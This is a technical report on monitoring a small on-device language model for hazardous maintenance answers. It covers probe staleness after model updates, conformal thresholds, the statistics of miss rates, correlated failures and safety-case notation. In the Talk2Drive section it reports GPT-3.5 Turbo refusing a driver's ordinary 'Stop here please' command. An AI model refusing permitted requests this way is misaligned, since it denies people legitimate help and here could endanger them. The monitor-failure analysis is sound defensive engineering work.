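A probe's weights fit the hidden states of one model. If an update changes those hidden states, the probe can become inaccurate even though the probe itself hasn't changed. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* calls this staleness and tests for it on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The study covers monitors for four tasks: detecting harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them. The researcher trained linear probes on six layers of each 16-bit model, with five probes per layer for each task, and did not change the probes after training. Each probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

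Five of the twelve updates were kinds of quantization. The experiments tested INT8 (8 bits) and NF4 (4 bits) on both models, but tested GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8 (which rounds both the weights and the hidden states to 8 bits) only on Qwen. Three updates fine-tuned the model with LoRA for general instructions, safety or privacy, and three more merged those LoRA matrices into the weights. The last used QLoRA. Each case in the table is one probe after one update.

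| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning damaged the probes far more than quantization did, even though LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those for unsafe requests.

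For harmful prompts, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024 over all the updates, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of these prompts that the median probe caught fell by 10 percentage points.

Bakker and Louizos repeated part of the study with a model closer to the handheld's. Quantization hardly affected their probes on Qwen2.5 7B, but on Qwen2.5 3B, AUROC fell by 0.036 with NF4 and by 0.023 with INT8, mostly because of one layer. Quantizing a small model to 4 bits may therefore degrade probes more than the larger study suggests. Neither study tested Q4_K_M, the format the handheld would probably use.

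### Predicting and repairing stale monitors

In the staleness study, the researcher also tried to predict, before testing the monitors on the updated model, which ones would fail. The predictions came from a statistical model that used information available beforehand, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. To evaluate the statistical model, the researcher compared its ranking of the losses with one based on past averages for similar cases.

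The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking for a type of update absent from the training data, compared with 0.58 for the averages. For a language model absent from the training data, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, an improvement smaller than the minimum set in advance. This is not surprising with only two models to learn from, but a maker with a new model would face the same situation. The prediction can help decide which monitors to test first, but it does not replace testing them.

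Repair worked better. The researcher ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models and calculated a map that turns the new hidden states back into approximations of the old ones. The original probe then read the corrected values. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired them all. A case counted as repaired if the probe recovered at least half of its lost AUROC, which is a lenient criterion, but the probes for personal information returned to about their original level of 0.855. Maps calculated from mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so not just any map would have produced the improvement.

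The repair does not have to slow the device down. If it multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix A before the probe applies its weights w, then w·(Ah) = (Aᵀw)·h, so the maker can calculate the new weights Aᵀw once and install them in the probe.

Bakker and Louizos avoid part of the problem by changing what the probe reads. They choose a few hundred reference texts and measure the angle between the current hidden state and the hidden state for each text. The probe reads this list of angles, which has the same length for every model. After fine-tuning, the AUROC of their ordinary probes on Qwen2.5 3B fell by about 0.08 to 0.10, while the AUROC of probes that combined angles from several layers fell by 0.03 to 0.04.

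Such a probe can work on a different model, but not reliably. When predicting whether mathematical solutions were correct, a probe transferred to gpt-oss-20b had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. A depot that installs a new model would need labelled answers to check whether a transferred probe works on it.

### What can change when the weights do not

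Because the weights are fixed, a probe trained on the hidden states of the shipped 4-bit build won't need refitting for a model change until the next build. The maker can then run the old labelled answers through the new build and refit the probe without paying anyone to label those answers again. A sample of the new build's own answers would still need labelling.

The questions and the prompt can both change while the build stays the same. A new type of cabinet brings unfamiliar terms and procedures, which can reduce accuracy considerably, as the change from one set of mathematical problems to another did. If the maker adds a sentence to the fixed instructions, the hidden states for all the later tokens change. Bakker and Louizos report that their angle-based probes were robust to prompt changes, but the handheld's maker would have to repeat the monitor's tests to know whether its own probe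 was.

A new runtime version may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect of such small differences while keeping the weights unchanged. He trained 768 probes to recognise spam or the sentiment of film reviews, using models with 4 to 8 billion weights, then varied the numerical precision and the number of inputs processed together.

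When the probes read the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts changed between the two runs. At the 20th generated token, 2.8% changed, nearly all because the runs had generated different text. The text differed because rounding had changed the choice between almost equally probable tokens. Where the tokens differed, 12.9% of the verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where they matched.

The changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, as they did with Kaya's 8-bit builds, so overall accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points at the 20th token. The handheld's maker should therefore run the same kind of paired comparison on the monitor's verdicts after a runtime update. Khatri did not test quantized weights or different runtime versions, so the rates on the handheld could differ.

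One combination, Gemma 3 4B in the 16-bit format fp16, failed completely. The model produced values too large for the format, and most of its hidden states became "not a number", a marker for an invalid result. In most programming languages, checking whether such a value exceeds a threshold returns false, so a simple monitor would not raise an alarm. The handheld should treat an invalid score as an alarm.

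### From harmful conversation to wrong instructions

Except in the experiments on mathematical problems, these probes learned to recognise harmful requests, harmful advice, personal information and similar features of conversation. None of the experiments tested probes on maintenance answers with two steps in the wrong order or a missing warning. Like a general guard classifier, a probe trained on harmful conversation is unlikely to flag such an answer. The hidden states may still contain some sign of the error, but the maker would have to train a probe on maintenance answers to find out.

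Collecting the labels would be slow. The staleness study used up to 500 examples of each class per monitor. If 2% of the handheld's answers are hazardous, the maker would need about 25,000 answers to find 500 hazardous ones. The device could produce them in 35 hours, but a qualified person marking one a minute would need more than 400 hours. Writing wrong answers on purpose would be faster, but the probe might then learn to recognise the writer's style, or text that the model would never have produced, instead of the model's own mistakes.

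The timings also don't come from edge devices. AERIC ran on a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, and Khatri used data-centre GPUs. A small device should handle a probe's arithmetic easily, and one hidden state of 2,048 16-bit numbers takes only 4 kilobytes. Reading the hidden state from the runtime could be harder, particularly on an accelerator that runs the whole model as one compiled program and returns only the final result. The maker's timing tests of the shipped build should therefore include the probe.

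## Statistical theory: what a monitor's error rates allow one to claim

Suppose the handheld's maker has chosen a monitor and measured its miss and false-alarm rates on the shipped build. The maker still has to work out how often a technician will hear a dangerous answer, and whether the test was large enough to support that estimate.

### From error rates to errors per hour

This example uses invented figures. A technician asks the handheld 20 questions an hour, and the model gives a hazardous answer to 2% of them. The monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

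| Event | Calculation | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a hazardous answer | 20 × 0.02 | 0.40 |
| The monitor catches it | 0.40 × 0.90 | 0.36 |
| It reaches the technician | 0.40 × 0.10 | 0.04 |
| The monitor flags an acceptable answer | 19.6 × 0.05 | 0.98 |

With the monitor, the technician hears a hazardous answer once in 25 hours instead of once in 2.5 hours. The monitor also raises about one false alarm an hour. Only 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.98), or 27%, of its alarms are real, so the fallback usually replaces an acceptable answer. A better model would lower that share, to about 8% if it made hazardous errors on only 0.5% of questions.

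Suppose the target is one injury in a million hours. The monitor lets through 0.04 hazardous answers an hour, which is 40,000 times that rate. To meet the target alone, the monitor would need a miss rate of one in 400,000. Otherwise, other barriers would have to keep all but one in 40,000 of the answers it lets through from causing injury. They would do so if technicians recognised nine wrong steps in ten, an interlock that cuts the supply when the panel opens worked 99 times in 100, and insulated gloves prevented 39 of every 40 remaining injuries (10 × 100 × 40 = 40,000). Each of those figures would need its own evidence, and multiplying them assumes that the barriers fail independently.

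Such a low target looks less extreme for a whole fleet. A thousand handhelds, each used for 1,000 hours a year, accumulate a million hours annually, so the target allows one injury a year. The monitor would let through 40,000 hazardous answers in that time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend aviation's much stricter limit in the same way. At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

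### How much test data a miss rate needs

If the true miss rate is p, the chance that the monitor catches all of n independent hazardous errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The table applies this rule to the handheld, assuming a 2% error rate and one minute to mark each answer.

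| Miss rate to claim | Hazardous errors, none missed | Labelled queries | Marking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 1,500 | 25 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 15,000 | 250 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 150,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 400,000 | 1.2 million | 60 million | 1 million hours |

The maker should plan to test the monitor on more errors than the table lists, because a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% would catch all 300 errors only 22% of the time. A single miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 4.7/n, so the maker would then need about 475 errors to claim a miss rate of at most 1%.

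The errors also have to be reasonably independent. If the model consistently answers that one minute is long enough for a capacitor to discharge, asking about it in 30 different ways produces 30 wrong answers but little more information than one. The rule also holds only if the maker chose the monitor before looking at these errors. A maker who tries ten monitors on the same 300 errors and keeps the best is more likely to get a perfect score by chance than one who tests a single monitor.

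The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure because acceptable answers are plentiful. If a monitor raises 50 alarms on 1,000 acceptable answers, its estimated false-alarm rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points.

### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA analysed it for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a program fails with probability p on each input and receives K inputs an hour, its probability of failing within t hours is:

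P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take an average of over a million years with a single test system, or 114 years with 10,000 systems running in parallel.

A device that receives few inputs should be easier to test, because a laboratory can feed it questions faster than users do. Butler and Finelli give the expected testing time to the first failure as RKt/P, where R is the hours per test, K is the number of inputs per hour in use, and P is the probability of failure over t hours of use. With 20 questions an hour, five seconds per test and a target of one failure in a million hours, the expected time is about 3.2 years. Claiming that target has been met with 95% confidence takes three times as long with no failures, or 9.5 years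 on one handheld and about five weeks on 100.

The machine time is therefore manageable, but somebody has to mark the 60 million answers. That would take a million hours, or about 600 working years for one person. Butler and Finelli anticipated this problem too, noting that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers tried to fix a fault after every failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in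 5,000 years of operation.

A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a long run without failures after the fix seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it in a safety-critical program. For the handheld, that run would have to start again with each new build.

Measurement is still useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". A miss rate of 10% or 1% is modest in this sense, and the maker can measure it. However, the result would cover only one barrier and would not directly measure injuries per million hours.

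### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

The maker may also want to use labelled answers to choose an alarm threshold that limits the monitor's errors. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that does this for any bounded loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Misses qualify because making a monitor stricter never makes it miss more.

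Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply the method to language models. Their scores run in the opposite direction from the risk scores discussed so far, with a high score meaning that an answer looks safe, so the monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold λ. Suppose the maker has n hazardous answers for calibration, and a threshold λ misses m(λ) of them. To keep the miss rate below a limit ε, the maker chooses the smallest λ for which:

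(m(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Adding 1 to the numerator amounts to assuming that the monitor will miss the next hazardous answer. This makes the threshold stricter when there is little data.

For example, with 19 hazardous answers and a limit of 10%, one miss gives 2/20, which meets the limit exactly, but two give 3/20, which exceeds it. If the three highest safety scores among these answers are 0.91, 0.74 and 0.66, the threshold has to be just above 0.74, say 0.75, so that the monitor misses only the answer that scored 0.91. With fewer than nine hazardous answers, no threshold satisfies the formula even without misses, and the device would have to use the fallback every time.

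The guarantee concerns an average. If many makers each collected 19 hazardous answers and set a threshold in this way, their miss rates would average at most 10%. But an individual maker could be unlucky. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% is the chance that no more than one of the 19 answers came from the highest-scoring tenth of all hazardous answers:

0.9¹⁹ + 19 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.42

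A safety case for one product with one threshold would therefore have a 42% chance of relying on a false claim. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which chooses λ so that an upper confidence bound on the miss rate stays below the limit. At 95% confidence, a limit of 10% requires at least 29 hazardous answers, as the earlier rule does before rounding.

Both versions assume that the calibration data and the field data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined data is equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this as a condition of the main theorem. For the handheld, exchangeability requires the hazardous answers in the test to resemble those in service, with the same build and a similar mix of cabinets, procedures and question phrasings.

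A valid threshold can still withhold many answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a share μ of all answers is wrong and at most a share α of the delivered answers may be wrong, any method has to withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all answers. In the handheld example, 0.21% of the delivered answers are hazardous. A perfect monitor could reach that figure by withholding 1.8% of the answers, whereas the hypothetical monitor in the example withholds 6.7%. For harder tasks, even the minimum can be large. Qwen2.5 3B had an error of 42% when Kotte used it to extract names from news text, so a 10% limit would require withholding at least 36% of the outputs.

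### The CRC Monitor

Schirmer and colleagues built the CRC (conformal risk control) Monitor, which uses a separate verifier model to score the answer after every step, such as a line of reasoning or a turn of conversation. It stops the answer the first time a score falls below the threshold λ. In the main experiments, they used the same kind of formula to calibrate λ to limit false alarms, then measured how many unsafe outputs the monitor caught.

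The paper compares it with e-valuator, a more complex monitor that learns how the whole history of scores differs between good and bad outputs. One test used Claude Haiku 4.5's and Mistral 7B's solutions to mathematical problems, of which Haiku solved 90% and Mistral 26%. Two other tests used harmful conversations. The paper presents the results as charts. The table gives approximate readings for a false-alarm limit of 20%, taken from *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary on a DeepLearning.AI site.

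| Test | Unsafe outputs caught, CRC Monitor | Unsafe outputs caught, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% |

The CRC Monitor stayed within its false-alarm limits and generally raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through a wrong mathematical solution. The choice of verifier affected the results more than the statistical method did. The FineHarm tests used a verifier trained on that dataset, while the Red Teaming tests used Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model. A limit on false alarms holds even if the verifier's score is nearly useless, but the monitor then catches very little.

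In a further experiment, they calibrated the threshold to limit the miss rate instead. This limit also held, but setting it low caused many false alarms. They know of no other monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a limit on the miss rate, which is the error rate that matters most for the handheld.

The mathematics verifier has 7 billion weights, more than twice as many as the handheld's model. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also tried a score that takes less computation, the lowest token probability in each step. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this score detected about half of Mistral's wrong solutions, while the verifier detected over 90%. On the handheld, a 30% false-alarm rate would mean about six false alarms an hour.

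The guarantee also depends on the labels. Another language model, o3-mini, labeled solutions as correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers. If a grader fails to notice that answers omit a capacitor warning, the limit on the monitor's misses will not cover those omissions.

A monitor with a good AUROC may still not produce useful first alerts when the permitted false-alarm rate is low. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites tests of an earlier monitor, PrefixGuard, that showed this.

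### When the questions change and no labels return

Suppose the company installs a new type of cabinet, and half of the technicians' questions are now about it. On these questions, the model's hazardous error rate is 6% and the monitor's miss rate is 40%, while everything else stays the same. These figures are also invented.

| Per hour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous answers that reach the technician | 0.04 | 0.26 |
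| Alarms, real and false | 1.34 | 1.50 |

The technician now hears a hazardous answer about every four hours instead of every 25, but the number of alarms in 100 hours would rise only from about 134 to 150. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about 12, so a device that counts its own alarms would probably not detect the change.

Some changes are impossible to detect from inside the device. If a manufacturer replaces a capacitor with one that takes ten minutes to discharge, technicians may ask the same question as before and get the same answer, with the same hidden states and monitor score, even though the answer is now wrong. Only someone who knows about the new part can recognize the error.

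Several methods try to handle drift. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to data that are not exchangeable by weighting the calibration examples differently, but the maker would need to know which calibration examples resemble the new questions. Other methods adjust the threshold during use, but they require feedback on which answers were wrong.

Kotte tested fixed thresholds by calibrating them on one dataset and applying them to another. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 runs. This result overstates the effect of drift, because the models were wrong on at least 40% of the questions in the new datasets, so a threshold could meet the target only by withholding a large share of the answers. An adaptive method did no better in these runs, but its results need checking because the update rule as printed lowers the threshold after errors,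 which would let more answers through.

Kotte's theoretical result is that no method can guarantee a limit on errors while still delivering answers if the device receives labels only for the answers it delivers and the questions can change in any way. A monitor that received a label for every input, including those whose answers it withheld, kept to the target in all 16 runs, but the offline handheld receives no labels.

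At the depot, a reviewer can mark a random sample of 500 delivered answers in roughly eight hours. Under the original conditions, about one delivered answer in 470 is hazardous, so the reviewer should find about one hazardous answer in the sample. After the new cabinets arrive, the reviewer should find about seven, which would reveal a change that does not show in the alarm count. Until the handheld returns to the depot, the maker can limit the risk by having the device refuse questions about cabinets that the calibration did not cover.

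### When the model and the monitor fail together

The first calculation multiplied a 2% error rate by a 10% miss rate. This is correct if the 10% describes the monitor's performance on this model's own hazardous errors, because:

P(error and miss) = P(error) × P(miss, given an error)

The estimate of one hazardous answer every 25 hours is wrong if the maker measured the monitor's 10% miss rate on errors other than the model's own, such as wrong answers that someone wrote on purpose. Suppose the model confidently repeats half of its real errors, and the monitor misses 60% of these and 10% of the rest. The overall miss rate is then 35%, and a hazardous answer reaches the technician every seven hours. Tan and colleagues' experiments make such a high miss rate on repeated errors plausible, since semantic entropy did no better than chance on errors that the model repeated consistently.

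Adding a second monitor raises the same problem. If two monitors have miss rates a and b, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

P(both miss) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

If two monitors each miss 10% of errors, both miss the same error 1% of the time when their misses are independent (r = 0), 5.5% when the correlation r is 0.5, and 10% when they always miss the same errors. Two monitors that read the same hidden states may well be closer to 10% than to 1%.

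Butler and Finelli examined the assumption that failures are independent for aircraft computers that run three separately written programs and take a majority vote. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two fail together about three times in a trillion runs, so at one run a second the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the system's failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1% an hour.

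Knight and Leveson found experimental evidence against independence when they ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict, apparently because different programmers found the same inputs difficult.

Testing the parts separately cannot show whether they fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so joint failures should occur about once in 10 billion hours if the programs are independent. If joint failures instead occurred once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably still not detect one. A maker who took that result as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

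The maker should therefore run the model and all its monitors on the same questions and count the hazardous answers that no monitor catches. The 3/n rule then applies to the combination. If two monitors together catch all of 300 hazardous errors, the maker can claim only that they jointly miss at most about 1% of such errors, even if multiplying their separately measured miss rates gives a much lower figure.

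Independence is easier to defend for barriers that do not process the answer. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that hardware in separate enclosures with separate power supplies breaks down independently. Similarly, an interlock that cuts the power when the panel opens is unaffected by how the question is worded. The technician's judgement is less independent, because a fluent but wrong step that the monitor fails to flag may also sound normal to the technician.

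### RoMA: how often a small change flips a verdict

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) estimates how likely a small random change to an input is to make a classifier change its verdict. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, adapted it from image classifiers to text. It works in four steps:

1. Take an input that the classifier labels correctly and make up to 1,000 variants, for instance by replacing words with similar ones.
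2. Run the classifier on every variant and record the highest confidence it gives to a wrong label.
3. Test whether these confidence values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, apply a mathematical transformation and test again.
4. Use their mean μ and standard deviation σ to estimate the share that would exceed a limit c, as 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.

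If the mean is 0.20, the standard deviation 0.10 and the limit 0.50, the limit is three standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is 0.13%.

RoMA needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its weights. Its estimate covers small changes to a known input, not whether the classifier labels new inputs correctly, and it does not apply to free-form answers such as the handheld's instructions. Levy and colleagues used it to test two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, that classify film reviews as positive or negative.

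The confidence values followed a normal distribution for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. With typing errors instead of similar words, the values failed the normality test even after the transformation, but RoMA's estimates were still close. For one version, RoMA estimated that 94.44% of the misspelled variants would keep the correct label, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%.

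Levy and colleagues also compared RoMA with an exact method on six small artificial networks, and the results differed by at most one percentage point. An error of that size is acceptable when failures are common, as they were in these networks, but it is far too large for estimating a failure rate of one in a million. To estimate a rate of one in a billion, RoMA would have to extend the bell curve to six standard deviations, and 1,000 samples provide almost no evidence about its shape that far out.

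Because the monitor is a classifier, the handheld's maker could use RoMA to estimate how often harmless rewording changes the monitor's verdict. The maker would need to check that the replacement words preserve the meaning. A program may treat "before" and "after" as interchangeable because they occur in similar contexts, but swapping them in a maintenance step should change the verdict.

### A proposal for statistical certification

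*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a safety certificate based on RoMA. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability δ and the range of input changes ε the certificate covers. The developer then samples inputs from that range, applies RoMA to each, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the resulting upper bound is at most δ.

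The assessor must be able to query the system and read its confidence scores, so a text-only interface would not be enough, but the procedure requires no access to the weights. It would therefore suit an independent assessor of the handheld better than a method that reads hidden states. The assessor could also repeat it on every new build.

The certificate would leave out much of what matters for the handheld, because the procedure starts only from inputs that the system already handles correctly. This excludes the questions that the model gets wrong as originally worded, the 2% in the example. The sampling margin also does not cover errors in the normal curve fitted to each input.

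Sample size is another obstacle. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1. With n samples and a permitted error probability of a, the margin is √(ln(1/a) / (2n)). For the handheld's maker to claim a miss rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence with this margin, the monitor would have to catch about 15,000 hazardous errors without a miss, 50 times as many as under the 3/n rule.

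Levy and Perl use a target of one failure in a billion operating hours for an automatic braking system. They note that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance, but do not calculate it themselves. If the target is treated as a failure probability per input, the inequality requires more than 2 × 10¹⁸ inputs at their suggested confidence of 99%, even if the system never fails. A system that processes many images an hour would need a still lower failure probability per image. For the braking example, they describe how to divide the risk among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, but report no measurements.

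Their evidence for RoMA's accuracy is also weaker than they suggest. They present its agreement with the exact method as a result on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, but the agreement comes only from the six artificial networks. In Levy and colleagues' experiments, the exact method timed out on all of the collision-avoidance networks.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality assumption often fails for language models, that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the certificate becomes invalid if conditions leave the tested range. The first stage of their proposal is the more useful one for the handheld. A regulator or customer could set the acceptable miss rate and the list of cabinets before testing, and the maker could then test the whole device on errors its own model produced.

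## Safety arguments and the place of a monitor in them

A well-measured miss rate is not enough to show that the handheld is safe. The maker also has to explain how the monitor prevents an injury, clearly enough that an assessor can find the weak points in the argument. Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

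### Goal structuring notation

The current rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), a free document from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a network of safety engineers. A diagram contains these elements:

- A goal is a claim, such as "the handheld always gives the capacitor warning before the capacitor step".
- A strategy explains how several smaller goals support a larger one, for example by covering the handheld's four hazardous outputs one at a time.
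- A solution points to evidence, such as a test report.
- Context, assumptions and justifications state the conditions of the argument, such as the type of cabinet or the technicians' training.

Adelard, which sells software for safety arguments, describes how engineers split each goal into sub-goals until they can point directly to evidence for each one. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) restricts which elements of the argument can connect. Astah's drawing-program manual, *Model Elements in GSN*, allows a strategy, such as a general statement about testing, to lead to a goal but not directly to a solution, such as a test report. Engineers therefore have to write down the claim that the report supports. They can also mark a goal "undeveloped" if they have not finished the argument below it.

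SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists dialectic and confidence arguments among the areas that changed. In a dialectic argument, engineers draw each objection beside the claim it challenges. A confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting a piece of evidence, such as the qualifications of the person who labelled the answers. Even a tidy diagram can omit a hazard, so an assessor has to look for missing goals as well as weak evidence.

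### The Talk2Drive argument

Feakins and colleagues built their test of spoken driving commands around a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) argument. Its top goal is that the voice-controlled feature is safe within a particular vehicle design and area of use. They consider two causes of delayed steering: the model's slowness, which they assess under ISO 21448, and behaviour the driver did not intend, which they assess under ISO/PAS 8800.

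ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A model that works as designed but takes five seconds to answer can create such a hazard. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO says it describes safety properties that can support an assurance claim, but gives no details of specific methods such as deep neural networks.

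ISO/PAS 8800 uses the term "value alignment" for behaviour that matches human values and the "expected human intent" of the system. Feakins and colleagues note that the document covers this in only a few short sections. It suggests adversarial testing, robustness testing, ethical frameworks, value specification and reward modelling. Reward modelling requires further training, so a manufacturer that cannot change the model's weights has to rely on the other four methods. Value specification usually means writing instructions into the prompt, which relies on the model to apply the rules to its own behaviour.

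### Four models and 30 spoken commands

Talk2Drive transcribes the driver's speech with Whisper, a speech recognition program. The language model receives this text with a prompt for the current type of road and selects a script, which operates the vehicle. Feakins and colleagues spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each model, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park. They compared each model's choice of script with the one selected by simple keyword rules.

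| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreement with the keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model only) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

The delays cover the time from speech to script, except for the Gemini mean, which leaves out speech recognition. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 50 metres during the shortest mean delay and almost 3 kilometres during the longest single delay. Speech recognition took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average, during which the car travels more than 30 metres, so a faster language model would remove only part of the delay.

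These delays come from vendors' large general-purpose models. An edge device avoids network delays but usually has a slower processor, so it could respond faster or more slowly.

The researchers stress that matching the keyword rules does not make a response correct. For "Please speed up", the rules selected a change to the left lane. All four models did the same, so a questionable response counted as agreement four times. The difference between 17 and 21 matches is only about one standard error, too small to rank the models.

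The models did not receive the same text, because Whisper made different mistakes in each run. In one run, Whisper returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a change to the left lane. In another, Whisper reduced a request to wait for an oncoming vehicle to the word "you", and Gemini selected the stop script. Stopping was correct, but nothing in the transcript supported it. A few lines of ordinary code could block any action that follows an empty transcript.

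When the driver said "Stop here please" at the intersection, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." Suppliers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this refusal would have left the car moving. The keyword rules selected the stop script for the same words, so a system that used them as a fallback would have obeyed the driver.

Feakins and colleagues included a goal for a safety monitor in their diagram but left it incomplete, because it was unclear how such a monitor would operate.

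### Run-time assurance

Engineers know how such a monitor can work when the actions are simpler than answering a question. In run-time assurance, a complex component proposes an action, a simple checker compares it with fixed limits, and a verified backup takes over if the action falls outside them. The safety argument then depends mainly on the checker and the backup.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. The arrangement works as follows:

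1. An AI system chooses the flight path.
2. A conventional navigation system works out the aircraft's position.
3. A checker compares that position with the boundary.
4. If the aircraft breaks the limit, a conventional guidance system overrides the AI.

The checker needs information that does not come from the AI, though it does not need to know why the AI chose a bad path. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never predicted her path. A checker that relied on the same software would have received the same faulty information.

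The handheld could fail in a similar way. If speech recognition mishears the cabinet's number, the model answers about the wrong cabinet. A monitor that compares answers with the manual then checks this one against the wrong page and finds no error.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range without stopping it, and a shutdown system stops it if it leaves that range. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, and the limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

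### Physical limits and doubtful text

The aircraft's checker compares a measured position with a boundary. A learned text monitor has nothing comparable to measure, so it uses patterns in earlier examples to estimate whether a sentence is wrong. Other checks fall between these extremes.

| Check | What it compares | After a failed check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace boundary | Measured position with a fixed limit | Conventional guidance takes over | Covers only one hazard |
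| Safety net | Input with a table of the network's known errors | The table supplies the correct output | Needs every correct output in advance |
| Cognition envelope | Proposed plan with a separate probability model | A human reviews the plan | The probability model may be wrong |
| Rule about wording | Answer with required words or steps | The device withholds the answer | Unexpected wording |
| Learned text monitor | Text, probabilities or hidden states with learned patterns | The device uses its fallback | Gives only an estimate |

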